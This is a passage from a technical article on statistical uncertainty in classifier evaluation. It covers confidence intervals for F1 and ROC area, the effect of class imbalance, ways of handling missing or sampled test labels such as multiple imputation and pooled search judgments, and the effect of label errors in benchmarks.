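Bowyer and colleagues derive the same result from all four cells and give it as one formula:

SE(F1) = √[ F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN) ]

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 63.3% to 82.1%. Like the Gaussian interval for accuracy, it has no width when the score is 0% or 100%.

Lam and colleagues recommend calculating a Wilson interval for J and converting its limits instead, which gives 62.5% to 81.0% here. They compared methods in 18 settings, simulating a million tests in each, with test sets of 25 to 5,000 cases. On small test sets, the Gaussian interval's coverage was far below 95%, the converted Clopper–Pearson interval's was far above it, and the converted Wilson interval's was close to it. All the methods did well on large test sets.

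They also give a real example, a language model that finds suggestions in posts from a software forum. The test set has 833 posts, but only 131 of them are suggestions or were flagged as suggestions by the model. F1 is 74.0%, and every method gives an interval 13 or 14 points wide, so the choice of method matters much less here than reporting an interval at all.

For other metrics, *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (2025) gives analytic formulas for confidence intervals, including joint intervals for several classifiers. Bowyer and colleagues note that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models left out confidence intervals for metrics that aren't simple averages.

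### Testing the F1 intervals

Bowyer and colleagues tested Bayesian, bootstrap and delta-method intervals for F1 with the same procedure and test sizes they used for accuracy, but drew the true probabilities of the four confusion-matrix cells from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. The Bayesian intervals stayed close to the nominal coverage. The bootstrap intervals contained the true F1 too rarely, and the delta method also did poorly on small tests.

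Some of these failures occur because the delta method and the bootstrap both give an interval with no width when F1 is exactly 0 or 100%. With a uniform Dirichlet distribution, every possible confusion matrix is equally likely, and counting the matrices shows that F1 takes one of these values in 60% of tests with three cases, 26% of those with ten and 3% of those with 100.

The Bayesian intervals' success is weaker evidence, because the true values were again drawn from the same distribution as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested a wrong prior for accuracy but report no such test for F1. Their simulation also provides little evidence about rare classes, because under a uniform Dirichlet distribution, fewer than 1% of the simulated populations would have 5% or fewer positives.

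A simulation by Anglin covers part of this gap. She fixed the share of positives at 10%, set the true precision and recall at values from 50% to 95%, and simulated 1,000 tests at each of many sample sizes between 30 and 500. With 30 to 100 cases, the coverage of the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90%. With 100 to 300 cases, it was often below 95%. Adding one imaginary case to each cell before resampling raised coverage to about 95% or more in nearly every setting.

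The uniform Dirichlet prior adds the same four imaginary cases. Anglin's result therefore indirectly supports the Bayesian interval, and it was obtained at fixed true values, not values drawn from the prior. For a single F1 score, either the Dirichlet posterior or the converted Wilson interval seems like a good default, and both take a few lines of code.

### The area under the ROC curve

Computing the area under the ROC curve requires the score that the classifier gave each case, because a confusion matrix describes the classifier at only one threshold. The area is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case scores higher.

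The fraud test has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. Suppose the detector orders 95% of them correctly. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.95 × 0.05 / 47,500), or 0.1 percentage points. But each fraudulent payment appears in 950 pairs, so one fraud with a very low score can put hundreds of pairs in the wrong order. With only 50 frauds in the test, the actual standard error is larger than 0.1 points.

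James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a variance formula in 1982 that allows for this. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, set it out alongside several others. With A for the area, P positives and N negatives, it is

Var(A) = [ A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (PN)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than the same random negative. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than both of two random negatives. If pairs that share a case were independent, Q₁ and Q₂ would both equal A², and only the first term would remain.

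An evaluator can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from the scores. Hanley and McNeil also gave formulas that need only the area, A. They assume that the scores in each class follow exponential distributions, which makes Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For the fraud detector, these are 0.905 and 0.926, and the standard error is 2.2 points, about 22 times the figure for independent pairs.

More than 99% of that variance comes from the last term, which is close to (Q₂ − A²) / P. The variance therefore depends on the number of frauds and hardly at all on the number of legitimate payments. With ten times as many legitimate payments, the standard error would still be 2.2 points, but with twice as many frauds it would fall to 1.5.

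Cho and colleagues point out that the original formula's estimates are slightly too small on average, and that dividing by (P − 1)(N − 1) instead of PN corrects this. They also add a term for ties, which are common when a classifier gives rounded scores.

Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published a method in 1988 that makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores. It works like this:

1. For each positive case, calculate the share of negatives that score lower.
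2. For each negative case, calculate the share of positives that score higher.
3. Divide the variance of the first set of shares by P and the variance of the second set by N, then add the two.

For example, suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four negatives score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The positives outscore 100%, 100% and 75% of the negatives, respectively. The negatives are outscored by 67%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the positives. Both sets of percentages average 92%, which is the area under the curve. Their variances are 0.0208 and 0.0278, so the variance of the area is 0.0208/3 + 0.0278/4 = 0.0139, and the standard error is 12 percentage points.

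The Gaussian interval for this example would extend to 115%. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale, as in the logit-t interval, keeps it below 100%. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) tested DeLong's variance with this transformation in simulations, and coverage was close to 95% with as few as 63 cases in total. Seven cases are too few for any such method. For the fraud detector, the transformation changes the interval from 91%–99% to 89%–98%.

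*An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) shows that DeLong's variance can still be too large or too small on average in small samples, depending partly on ties. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so it would be tiny with the fraud detector's 47,500 pairs.

Tötsch and Hoffmann describe the ROC curve as a series of confusion matrices, one for each threshold, and say that their Dirichlet model would be harder to apply to the area under it. DeLong's method is quick enough that most evaluators won't need a Bayesian alternative.

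### Rare classes and the uniform prior

Adding one imaginary case per cell has a much larger effect when there are four true positives than when there are 40. Suppose the test had only five frauds, and the detector caught four of them and raised two false alarms. The observed recall is still 80%, but the posterior mean is 5/7, or 71%, with an interval of 36% to 96%. The prior also raises the estimated share of frauds from 0.5% to 0.7%, because two of its four imaginary payments are fraudulent.

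The prior isn't neutral about F1 either. It treats every set of cell probabilities as equally plausible, which implies only an 11% chance, before any data, that F1 is above 80%. If a test has five positives and the classifier finds them all with no false alarms, the interval's upper limit for F1 is 98.1%, which excludes a nearly perfect classifier. Tötsch and Hoffmann acknowledge a similar problem with their priors, which are flat for recall but not for other metrics.

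No prior is flat for every metric at once. A practical solution is to publish the four counts in the confusion matrix, so readers can apply the prior they prefer. Tötsch and Hoffmann's free web tool, for instance, needs only these counts to calculate the distribution of any common metric based on the matrix.

### Many classes

A classifier with K classes has a table of K × K cells, most of which represent errors. The uniform prior adds one imaginary case to each cell, and these cases can overwhelm the data. With ten classes, it adds 100 imaginary cases, 90 of them wrong. A classifier that gets 970 of 1,000 real cases right would then have a posterior mean accuracy of 980/1,100, or 89%, with a narrow interval that excludes the observed 97%.

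*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the model to a smaller table. Its classifier sorts X-ray images of welds into four classes, and the test set has 246 images. Each true class has its own Dirichlet distribution, with a prior equivalent to one imaginary image for each of the four possible answers. For a class with 60 images, all classified correctly, the posterior mean recall would be 61/64, or 95%. With a uniform beta prior on right versus wrong, it would be 61/62, or 98%.

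An evaluator who only wants accuracy or the recall of one class can avoid adding so many imaginary cases by merging all the wrong answers into a single cell. The full table is necessary when different errors have different consequences, as in the weld study, which uses the probabilities in a decision analysis. Giving each cell of the full table a prior weight of 1/K instead of 1 would limit each class to one imaginary case in total.

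Many papers report the average F1 over all classes, which gives every class equal weight. A class with five test cases then affects the average as much as one with 500, and the uncertainty in its F1 can account for most of the uncertainty in the average.

### When the share of positives changes

Test sets often contain a higher share of positives than the data the classifier will be used on, because positive cases are more expensive to collect. Recall and the true negative rate are each calculated within one class, so a change in the share of positives alone doesn't affect them, but it does change precision, F1 and accuracy. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) calculated 22 metrics for two confusion matrices with the same recall and true negative rate but different shares of positives. Half of the metrics differed between the two matrices.

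The class mix can have a large effect on F1. In the dataset behind Lam and colleagues' example, suggestions make up 50% of the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, but only 10% of the test set. The model's F1 on the test set is 74%. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would be 91% if suggestions made up 50% of the test set.

An evaluator can adjust the distribution of precision for a different share of positives, π:

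precision = π × recall / [ π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate ]

Each draw from the posterior gives a recall and a false positive rate, and the formula turns them into a precision at the new π. Tötsch and Hoffmann present this adjustment as an advantage of their model over Caelen's, but it also works with draws from the Dirichlet posterior, since recall and the false positive rate can be calculated from the four cell probabilities. The same approach is right for a test set designed to be, say, half positive, because its share of positives doesn't estimate the real-world share.

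If only 1% of real payments are fraudulent, the fraud detector's precision falls from 67% to 28%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 37%. The interval from the original test, 54% to 77%, doesn't overlap with this one. The adjustment assumes that the 1% is exact and that the detector catches frauds and raises false alarms at the same rates as in the test. If fraudsters have changed their methods since the evaluator collected the payments, recall will change too, and the evaluator will need new labelled cases to measure it.

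## What can be said when some test labels are missing?

If some labels are missing, an evaluator can fill them in at random many times, using an estimated probability for each case, and report the resulting distribution of scores. This works well if the probabilities are right for the cases with missing labels. Dropping those cases is simpler but can bias the score, and a larger test set doesn't remove the bias.

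Labels are often missing because outcomes take time to become known. Suppose a bank tests a fraud detector on last month's payments. The bank has identified some as fraudulent from customer complaints, but other cases are still open.

### Why labels go missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin:

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR).** A computer fault deletes the outcomes of 30% of payments, regardless of what kind of payments they are. Dropping these payments makes the score less precise but doesn't bias it.
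- **Missing at random (MAR).** Foreign banks report outcomes later, so foreign payments are more often unlabelled. Among foreign payments, however, frauds are no more likely to be unlabelled than legitimate payments. Dropping the unlabelled payments leaves too few foreign ones, which biases the score if the detector does better or worse on them. The bank can correct this because it knows which payments are foreign.
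- **Missing not at random (MNAR).** Victims report fraud within days, but the bank only marks a payment as legitimate after 90 days without a complaint. Whether a label is missing now depends on the label itself, even among payments that otherwise look the same.

MAR is hard to tell from MNAR because the evidence would be in the missing labels, so an evaluator usually has to know how the labels were collected.

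Dropping unlabelled cases can also bias one metric without biasing another. Recall is calculated only from the frauds. If frauds are missing labels more often than legitimate payments, but which frauds are missing them is random, the labelled frauds are still a fair sample of all frauds. Recall is then unbiased, but precision comes out too low. If the bank mostly investigates flagged payments, precision can be unbiased, but recall comes out too high because most of the frauds the detector missed have no label.

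Missing inputs cause similar problems. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) describes a dataset in which patients with the disease were missing about five times as many measurements as healthy patients. Deleting incomplete records removed 60.5% of the data and made healthy patients the majority. Accuracy and precision on the remaining records were no longer comparable with those on the full data.

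### Worst and best cases

Suppose the detector flagged 100 payments. The bank has labels for 70 of them, and 56 of those are frauds. The other 30 have no label yet. Most of these are foreign payments, and older data with complete outcomes suggest that each has a 60% chance of being fraudulent.

Dropping the 30 payments gives a precision of 56/70, or 80%. If none of the 30 are frauds, precision on the full test set is 56%, and if all of them are, it is 86%. These bounds require no assumptions about why the labels are missing. With the 60% probabilities, the expected number of frauds is 56 + 18 = 74, so expected precision is 74%. The number of frauds among the 30 has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 2.7, so the standard deviation of precision is 2.7 percentage points.

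The other metrics also depend on the payments that the detector let through. Suppose there are 900 of these. The bank has labels for 630, including 14 frauds, and the other 270 each have a 2% chance of being fraudulent.

| Metric | Unlabelled cases dropped | Worst case | Best case | Imputed mean | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80.0% | 56.0% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 2.7 |
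| Recall | 80.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% | 79.2% | 2.0 |
| F1 | 80.0% | 25.5% | 86.0% | 76.5% | 1.9 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 67.2% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 0.4 |

The gap between the bounds for accuracy always equals the share of missing labels, here 30 percentage points. For recall the gap is 70 points, because in the worst case all 270 unlabelled payments that got through are frauds. This is possible but extremely unlikely, so the bounds are safe but rarely useful when many labels are missing.

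### Filling in the labels at random

Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, propose a method that gives a whole distribution instead of two bounds. They treat each missing label as a *Bernoulli variable*, which is a coin flip with its own probability. Case i is positive with probability p_i, independently of the other cases. Their algorithm, Performance Estimation by Multiple Imputation (PEMI), has three steps:

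1. For each unlabelled case, draw a label that is positive with probability p_i.
2. Calculate the metric on the completed test set.
3. Repeat this many times, and use the results as the distribution of the metric.

Listing every possible combination of the missing labels is practical only up to about 15 labels. With 30 missing labels there are about a billion combinations, so sampling is necessary.

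The probabilities usually come from the classifier under test. Its raw scores are often poor probability estimates, so Dervovic and Cashmore first pass them through a *calibrator*, a function fitted on separate labelled data so that, for example, about 20% of cases given a probability of 20% are positive.

An evaluator without a calibrator could give every missing label a probability of ½, but then half of the 270 unlabelled payments that got through would count as frauds, and estimated recall would fall from 79% to 32%. Using the overall share of positives for every case instead would ignore that flagged payments are much more likely to be frauds than the rest.

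### The Gaussian version

PEMI-Gauss replaces the random draws with a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from formulas. The complexity of these formulas depends on the metric's denominator.

The evaluator knows the denominators of accuracy and precision without any labels, so both metrics are sums of Bernoulli variables divided by a fixed number. F1 equals 2TP / (flagged cases + positives), so its denominator, like that of recall, includes the number of positives. That number depends on the missing labels, so recall and F1 are each a ratio of two related random sums.

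For a sum Z in which label i has weight a_i, the mean and variance are

mean = Σ a_i p_i

variance = Σ a_i² p_i(1 − p_i)

Dervovic and Cashmore do not square the weights in the lemma that states the variance. This is a slip, since they square them in both the proof and a later theorem. It makes no difference when every weight is 1. But if we compute precision directly as a share in the example, each label has a weight of 1/100, and the unsquared formula would give a standard deviation of 27 percentage points instead of 2.7.

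For a ratio Z/W, the approximate mean is the mean of Z divided by the mean of W. Writing μ for means, σ for standard deviations and ρ for the correlation between Z and W, the variance is

( μ_Z² σ_W² + μ_W² σ_Z² − 2ρ σ_Z σ_W μ_Z μ_W ) / μ_W⁴

This is the delta method again. It gives the standard deviations for recall and F1 in the table.

How good is the normal approximation? Dervovic and Cashmore measure its error by the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest gap between two cumulative probability curves, which is always between 0 and 1. For accuracy and precision they use the Berry–Esseen theorem, a standard result on how quickly sums of independent variables approach a normal distribution. If n missing labels affect the metric, and v is the smallest value of p_i(1 − p_i) among them, then

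distance ≤ 0.56 / √(n v)

For the precision of the fraud detector, n is 30 and v is 0.24, so the bound is 0.21. The actual distance is about 0.08. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take more than 500 missing labels. The bound also depends on the single most predictable case. If one of the 30 payments had a fraud probability of 0.1%, the bound would rise above 3, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 1.

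For ratios, the bound has a second part:

√(2/π) × [ σ_W²(|μ_Z| + σ_Z²) + μ_W² ] / (σ μ_W³)

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratio. It requires the denominator to be many standard deviations above zero. It also requires 2|μ_Z| × |σ_W/μ_W − σ_Z/μ_Z| to be much larger than 1, which fails if the numerator and denominator have nearly the same relative spread.

The recall example meets the first condition but not the second, where the value is only 0.23. The two parts of the bound add up to about 1.9, so the bound is uninformative here. The bound also depends on the units. Counting payments in thousands would raise it above 1,000 without changing recall.

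The proof for ratios also assumes, without showing it, that the higher-order terms of a series are small. The theorem requires each label to have at least as much weight in the denominator as in the numerator. F1 doesn't meet this condition, because a flagged case's label counts twice in the numerator and once in the denominator. The proof also contains a longer form of the bound that doesn't need this condition.

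Doubts about the approximation matter little in practice, because anyone who has them can run PEMI itself with a few thousand draws. The area under the ROC curve needs simulation unless the test set is small, because its variance formula has on the order of n⁴ terms. For test sets of more than 120 cases, Dervovic and Cashmore run PEMI 10,000 times and fit a normal distribution to the results.

### How well did it work?

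Dervovic and Cashmore tested the method on six public datasets, including census incomes, credit records and the results of a video game. They divided each dataset into ten parts and used each part in turn as the test set. They trained a classifier made of decision trees and fitted the calibrator on the remaining data. They then hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the test labels, in two ways for each test set. This gave 120 trials for each setting, and in each trial they could compute the true score from the full set of labels.

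They compared PEMI with a bootstrap of the labelled cases only. This table shows how far the centre of each distribution was from the true answer on average, in percentage points, with 30% of the labels missing completely at random:

| Metric | PEMI-Gauss, calibrated | PEMI-Gauss, every p = ½ | PEMI-Gauss, p = share of positives | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
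| Recall | 1.1 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| F1 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 1.0 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The calibrated version was the most accurate for every metric. Both crude choices of probability were much worse than dropping the unlabelled cases, except for the area under the ROC curve, where the bootstrap also did badly. So without a good calibrator, PEMI can give worse estimates than leaving those cases out.

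Dervovic and Cashmore tested the shape of the distributions by finding the percentile at which the true value fell in each one. If the distributions are right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many trials. Their measure of departure from an even spread runs from 0, which is perfect, to 0.5, the worst possible. With 30% of labels missing, calibrated PEMI-Gauss scored between 0.02 and 0.06 for the four metrics based on the confusion matrix, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for the bootstrap.

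This second comparison is unfair to the bootstrap, which estimates how much the score would vary across new samples of cases. The true answer in these trials was the score on the same test set, most of which the bootstrap had already used. If a share m of the labels is missing at random, the finite-population correction reduces the error in predicting that score to √m times the ordinary sampling error. A bootstrap that estimated the sampling error exactly would therefore score about 0.15 with 10% missing, 0.12 with 20% and 0.09 with 30%. The reported figures for recall are close to these, at about 0.16, 0.13 and 0.09, so the bootstrap seems to have estimated the sampling error well.

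### The odd result for the area under the ROC curve

The bootstrap's error of 9.8 points for the area under the ROC curve is suspicious, because when labels are missing completely at random, the labelled cases are a random sample of the test set. The area calculated from them should be close to the area for the full set.

The bootstrap's error for the area under the curve was about 10 points whether 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels were missing, so missing labels don't appear to be the cause of that error. For the other metrics, the error grew as more labels went missing.

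A constant error suggests that the baseline calculated a different quantity. It may have used the classifier's yes-or-no predictions instead of its scores. The area would then equal the balanced accuracy at one threshold, which is often several points lower. This is only a guess, and Dervovic and Cashmore don't discuss the problem. Until someone explains the error, this row of the table isn't good evidence that PEMI beats the bootstrap.

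### Labels missing not at random

In a second set of trials, Dervovic and Cashmore made between 10% and 90% of the hidden labels positive, regardless of the share of positives in the data. All the methods did worse than before. Calibrated PEMI-Gauss still generally beat the bootstrap, except on recall.

When most of the hidden cases were negative, the calibrator overestimated their probability of being positive. PEMI therefore added too many positives to the denominator of recall and underestimated recall. When only 10% or 20% of the hidden labels were positive, even the crude probabilities gave better-shaped distributions for precision than the calibrated probabilities did.

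The bootstrap worked for recall because the chance that a label was hidden depended only on whether it was positive or negative. The positives that kept their labels were still a fair sample of all positives, so dropping the unlabelled cases didn't bias recall. A different MNAR mechanism, such as one that hid the labels of the most subtle frauds, would bias it.

PEMI needs the probability that a case is positive *given that its label is missing*. An ordinary calibrator estimates the probability for all similar cases, whether or not their labels are missing. The two are equal under MAR but can differ under MNAR. An evaluator can explore how much this matters with Bayes' rule. If a fraud's label is r times as likely to be missing as that of an otherwise similar legitimate payment, then

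odds of fraud if the label is missing = r × odds of fraud for all similar payments

For the 30 flagged payments, a 60% probability means odds of 1.5. Multiplying by r = 2 gives odds of 3, a probability of 75% and an expected precision of 78.5% on the full test set. With r = ½, expected precision is 68.9%. Dropping the unlabelled cases gave 80%, which would be right if r were about 2.7. The evaluator can't estimate r from the test set, but someone who knows how the bank closes its cases may be able to say which values are plausible.

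### Does the method survive a bad calibrator?

Dervovic and Cashmore prove what they call a robustness theorem, but it is narrower than their claim that the calibrator "can err significantly" without harming the result.

It supposes that each probability is itself a random draw from a beta distribution whose mean is the correct p_i. But flipping a coin whose bias is random gives heads exactly as often as flipping a coin with the average bias. The labels therefore have the same distribution as before, and that is the whole proof. The theorem's limit on the variance only ensures that the beta distribution exists. (Dervovic and Cashmore's numerical example of this limit is also about ten times too large. For a true probability of 0.0001, the limit is about 0.0001, not 0.000999.)

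A calibrator gives each case a fixed probability that may be wrong, and the effect on estimated precision depends on whether the errors are in the same direction. Suppose the probabilities for the 30 flagged payments are each off by about 20 percentage points, independently and in random directions. Most of the errors cancel, and the estimate of precision moves by only about 1.1 points. If the calibrator is instead 20 points too high for all 30, the estimate moves by 6 points.

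A shared error like this can easily push the true value out of the interval. PEMI's 95% interval for precision runs from 69% to 79%. If the true fraud rate among the unlabelled payments is 40% instead of 60%, this interval contains the full test set's precision only 42% of the time. With ten times as many payments, the interval would contain the true value even less often, because the standard deviation would shrink to 0.8 points while the error stayed at 6 points.

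Shared errors are common when the unlabelled cases come from a different source. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, studied the case where every label is missing. One simple method they tried counted a prediction as correct if the classifier gave it a probability above 70%. They trained a classifier on one set of handwritten digits and applied it to two other sets of digit images. The method estimated its accuracy at 10% and 44%, but its actual accuracy was 25% and 64%, respectively.

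On three sets of ordinary photographs, the same method came within about two points of the classifier's accuracy. Without labels, an evaluator couldn't have known which result to expect. A small random sample of the unlabelled cases is therefore worth labelling, even if that is expensive. If a bank investigates 20 of its 300 open cases and finds eight frauds where the calibrator predicted 12, the calibrator may be overestimating fraud across all 300.

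### Adding the sampling uncertainty

PEMI describes what the score *on this test set* would be if all the labels were present. If the bank labels all 100 flagged payments and finds 74 frauds, PEMI's distribution shrinks to a single value, 74%. Precision would still vary between samples of 100 flagged payments, with a standard error of 4.4 points. An evaluator who wants the population score has to add this sampling uncertainty to PEMI's.

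The usual tool is *Rubin's rule*. The evaluator creates m completed test sets, calculates the score and its squared standard error on each, and combines them:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

W is the average squared standard error and measures sampling uncertainty. B is the variance of the m scores and measures uncertainty about the missing labels. The factor 1 + 1/m allows for the limited number of completed test sets. In the example, W is 0.00192 and B is 0.00072. With many completed sets, the standard error is √0.00264, or 5.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from 64% to 84%, about twice as wide as PEMI's.

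The rule assumes that the imputed labels come from the right distribution and that the score on a completed test set is roughly normal with a valid standard error. It also makes two assumptions that are easier to overlook.

One condition for Rubin's rule is that the imputations reflect uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, but PEMI keeps those fixed. Suppose the 30 labels were missing completely at random, and the evaluator filled them in by drawing labels at the 80% fraud rate of the 70 labelled payments. Rubin's rule would give a standard error of 4.6 points. The correct figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 70) = 4.8 points, since the imputed labels add no information. To get this from the rule, the evaluator has to draw a new fraud rate for each completed test set from the range that the 70 labels support, then draw the missing labels at that rate.

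The other assumption is that the imputation uses no information that the final analysis ignores. In the original example, the 60% came from older data. If that figure is exactly right, the estimate of 74% has a standard error of only √[(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6² − 0.74²) / 100] = 3.5 points, so the 5.1 from Rubin's rule is too cautious. An exact probability gives more information about the population than a single observed outcome does, so the missing outcomes add no uncertainty about the population score.

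For precision or accuracy, a simple alternative is to bootstrap the cases, using the label where there is one and the probability where there isn't. This gives the standard error of 3.5 points directly. If the calibration data are limited, the evaluator should also resample them and refit the calibrator in each bootstrap round. If the 60% came from only 50 older payments, the standard error would rise to about 4.0 points.

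### Unjudged documents in search

Dervovic and Cashmore say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to tackle missing labels in the evaluation of machine-learning models, but researchers who evaluate search engines had worked on a very similar problem for years.

A complete test set for a search engine would record whether each document is relevant to each query, but nobody can judge a million documents for every query. Organisers of shared tests usually *pool* the top results of all participating systems and judge only those. *TREC-COVID* (2020) describes a test collection built during the pandemic, with about 300 documents judged per topic in each round. It warns that judging the other documents the systems returned could reverse the ranking of two systems.

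Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman (2006), in *Minimal Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, treated each unjudged document as relevant with probability ½. They calculated the mean and variance of *average precision*, which is the precision at each relevant document's position, averaged over those documents. For example, if the relevant documents are in first and third place, average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%. They simulated 5,000 sets of judgments, found that the difference in average precision between two systems closely followed a normal distribution, and sketched a proof.

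This is the basic idea of PEMI-Gauss, applied to a different metric 19 years earlier. Dervovic and Cashmore don't cite it. Their claim still seems defensible if limited to distributions of standard classifier metrics such as recall and F1. They also added a calibrated probability for each case and tested the distributions against known answers.

Carterette and colleagues used their distribution to choose which document to judge next, picking the one with the largest expected effect on the comparison. They stopped when the probability that the apparent winner was really worse fell below 5%. Eight search systems were run on 60 new topics, and six annotators made 2,200 document judgments in two and a half hours. Pooling would have required 18,537. The resulting ranking of the systems matched their ranking on 200 older topics, except that the bottom two were swapped.

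Assuming that each unjudged document had a ½ probability of being relevant worked for ranking the systems but not for estimating their scores. The expected scores on the new topics ranged only from 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.11 to 0.30 on the older topics. Every system's results contained many unjudged documents, and giving them all the same probability pulled the scores together.

Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, use more realistic probabilities. They estimate *nDCG*, which gives more credit for highly relevant documents near the top of the list and divides the total by that of an ideal ranking. For each unjudged document, they draw a relevance grade based on how common each grade is among the judged documents. They may calculate these frequencies from all the judged documents for the query, from only those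 that the system returned, or by averaging the two.

On four test collections, the most likely value of the resulting distribution was closer to the true score than the scores from the two usual approaches. One approach removes unjudged documents from the list, which often overstates a system's score. The other counts them as irrelevant, which can greatly understate the score of a system that finds relevant documents older systems missed.

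Their work also shows that worst and best cases aren't always as simple to work out as they are for precision. Suppose a system returns an unjudged document followed by a slightly relevant one, and no other relevant documents are known. The simple upper and lower bounds for nDCG are then both 0.63. But if the unjudged document is more relevant than the other, the system's ranking is ideal and its true score is 1. The simple bounds don't account for the new judgment changing the ideal ranking as well as the system's own total.

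Unjudged documents are also a real example of labels that are not missing completely at random. In TREC-COVID, 37% of the judged documents were at least partly relevant, compared with 25% of the unjudged documents that assessors later checked. In an older collection, where Fröbe and colleagues simulated the missing judgments, the figures were 20% and 4%. In both cases, using the judged documents to estimate the probability that an unjudged document is relevant would give too high an estimate.

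### Labels missing by design

An evaluator who can't afford to label every case can choose which ones to label. Labels missing for this reason are the easiest kind of missing data to handle, because the evaluator knows each case's probability of being chosen. The evaluator then weights each labelled case by one divided by that probability.

Suppose the bank investigates all 100 flagged payments and a random tenth of the 900 that got through. It finds 74 frauds among the flagged payments and two among the 90 unflagged ones it checked. Each of those two counts as ten frauds, so estimated recall is 74 / (74 + 20), or 79%. Without this weighting, it would be 74/76, or 97%.

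The weights replace any model of the missing labels, so no calibrator is needed. The price is a larger random error. Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, give a formula that covers accuracy, precision, recall and F1. If b is a case's probability of being chosen, f and g are its contributions to the metric's numerator and denominator, and F is the estimated metric, then

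SE = √[ Σ (1/b)(1/b − 1)(f − F g)² ] / Σ (g/b)

with both sums over the labelled cases. Cases that are certain to be chosen add nothing to the error. In the example, all of it comes from the two missed frauds, and the standard error is 11 points. This covers only the error from not labelling the whole test set, so an evaluator who wants the population score has to add sampling uncertainty here too.

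The bank could get a smaller error than a random tenth gives by making some payments more likely to be chosen than others. Yilmaz and colleagues show that the error is smallest when a case's chance of being chosen is proportional to the typical size of f − F g, up to a maximum of 100%. For recall, this size is √p × (1 − F) for a flagged payment and √p × F for an unflagged one, where p is the probability of fraud. With recall near 79%, an unflagged payment with a 25% chance of fraud should be about twice as likely to be chosen as a flagged payment with an 81% chance, because a missed fraud changes the recall estimate more than another correct detection does.

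The evaluator has to estimate p before seeing any labels, and the obvious source is the classifier's probabilities. Yilmaz and colleagues found that trusting these completely could lead to overconfidence, so they replace p with 0.9p + 0.05, which moves it slightly toward 0.5. A bad estimate of p makes the selection less efficient, but the weights still correct for it. PEMI has no such correction, because it uses the probabilities directly in its estimate.

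They compared two ways of drawing the cases. *Importance sampling* draws one case at a time with replacement, so it can pick the same case twice. *Poisson sampling* includes or skips each case by a separate random draw, which lets the evaluator include the most important ones with certainty. Poisson sampling had the lower error in theory and in their experiments.

Small samples remain a problem. If 20 frauds got through and the bank checks each unflagged payment with a probability of 10%, it has a 12% chance of finding none of them. Estimated recall is then 100% with a standard error of zero. Yilmaz and colleagues add a constant to keep the standard error above zero, but the constant is far too small to give a realistic interval.

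The weights can also fail when someone reuses the labels to evaluate a new system. Fröbe and colleagues point out that a new search engine may return documents that had no defined probability of being judged, because no earlier system had ranked them highly. In *Robust Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Carterette therefore calls a set of judgments reusable only if it lets researchers accurately assess how confident to be in their evaluations of new systems. A simple precaution for the bank is to give every payment at least a small chance of investigation, including those that the current detector rates as safe.

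## What if the labels are wrong, disputed or given by an AI judge?

Wrong labels shift a score away from the true value, and a larger test set doesn't correct the shift. Suppose a system answers 90% of all questions correctly, but 5% of the questions have a wrong answer key, which the system never matches. Its expected score is 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%. With 100 questions, the 95% Wilson interval contains the true 90% about 62% of the time. With 1,000 questions, this falls to less than 1% because the interval has narrowed around 85.5%.

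The interval accounts for random variation in the number of miskeyed questions in the sample, but not for the average shift of 4.5 points, which is the same at every test size.

### Audits of answer keys

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. Software flagged labels that conflicted with a classifier's predictions, and five crowdworkers looked at each flagged item, or at a sample of them in the largest sets. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% across the ten sets, and was 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST and 6% for the photographs in ImageNet. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the labels that the software didn't flag.

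Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels in two image sets did not change the ranking of models. But larger models had learned to reproduce the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the prevalence of images that had been mislabelled rose by 6%.

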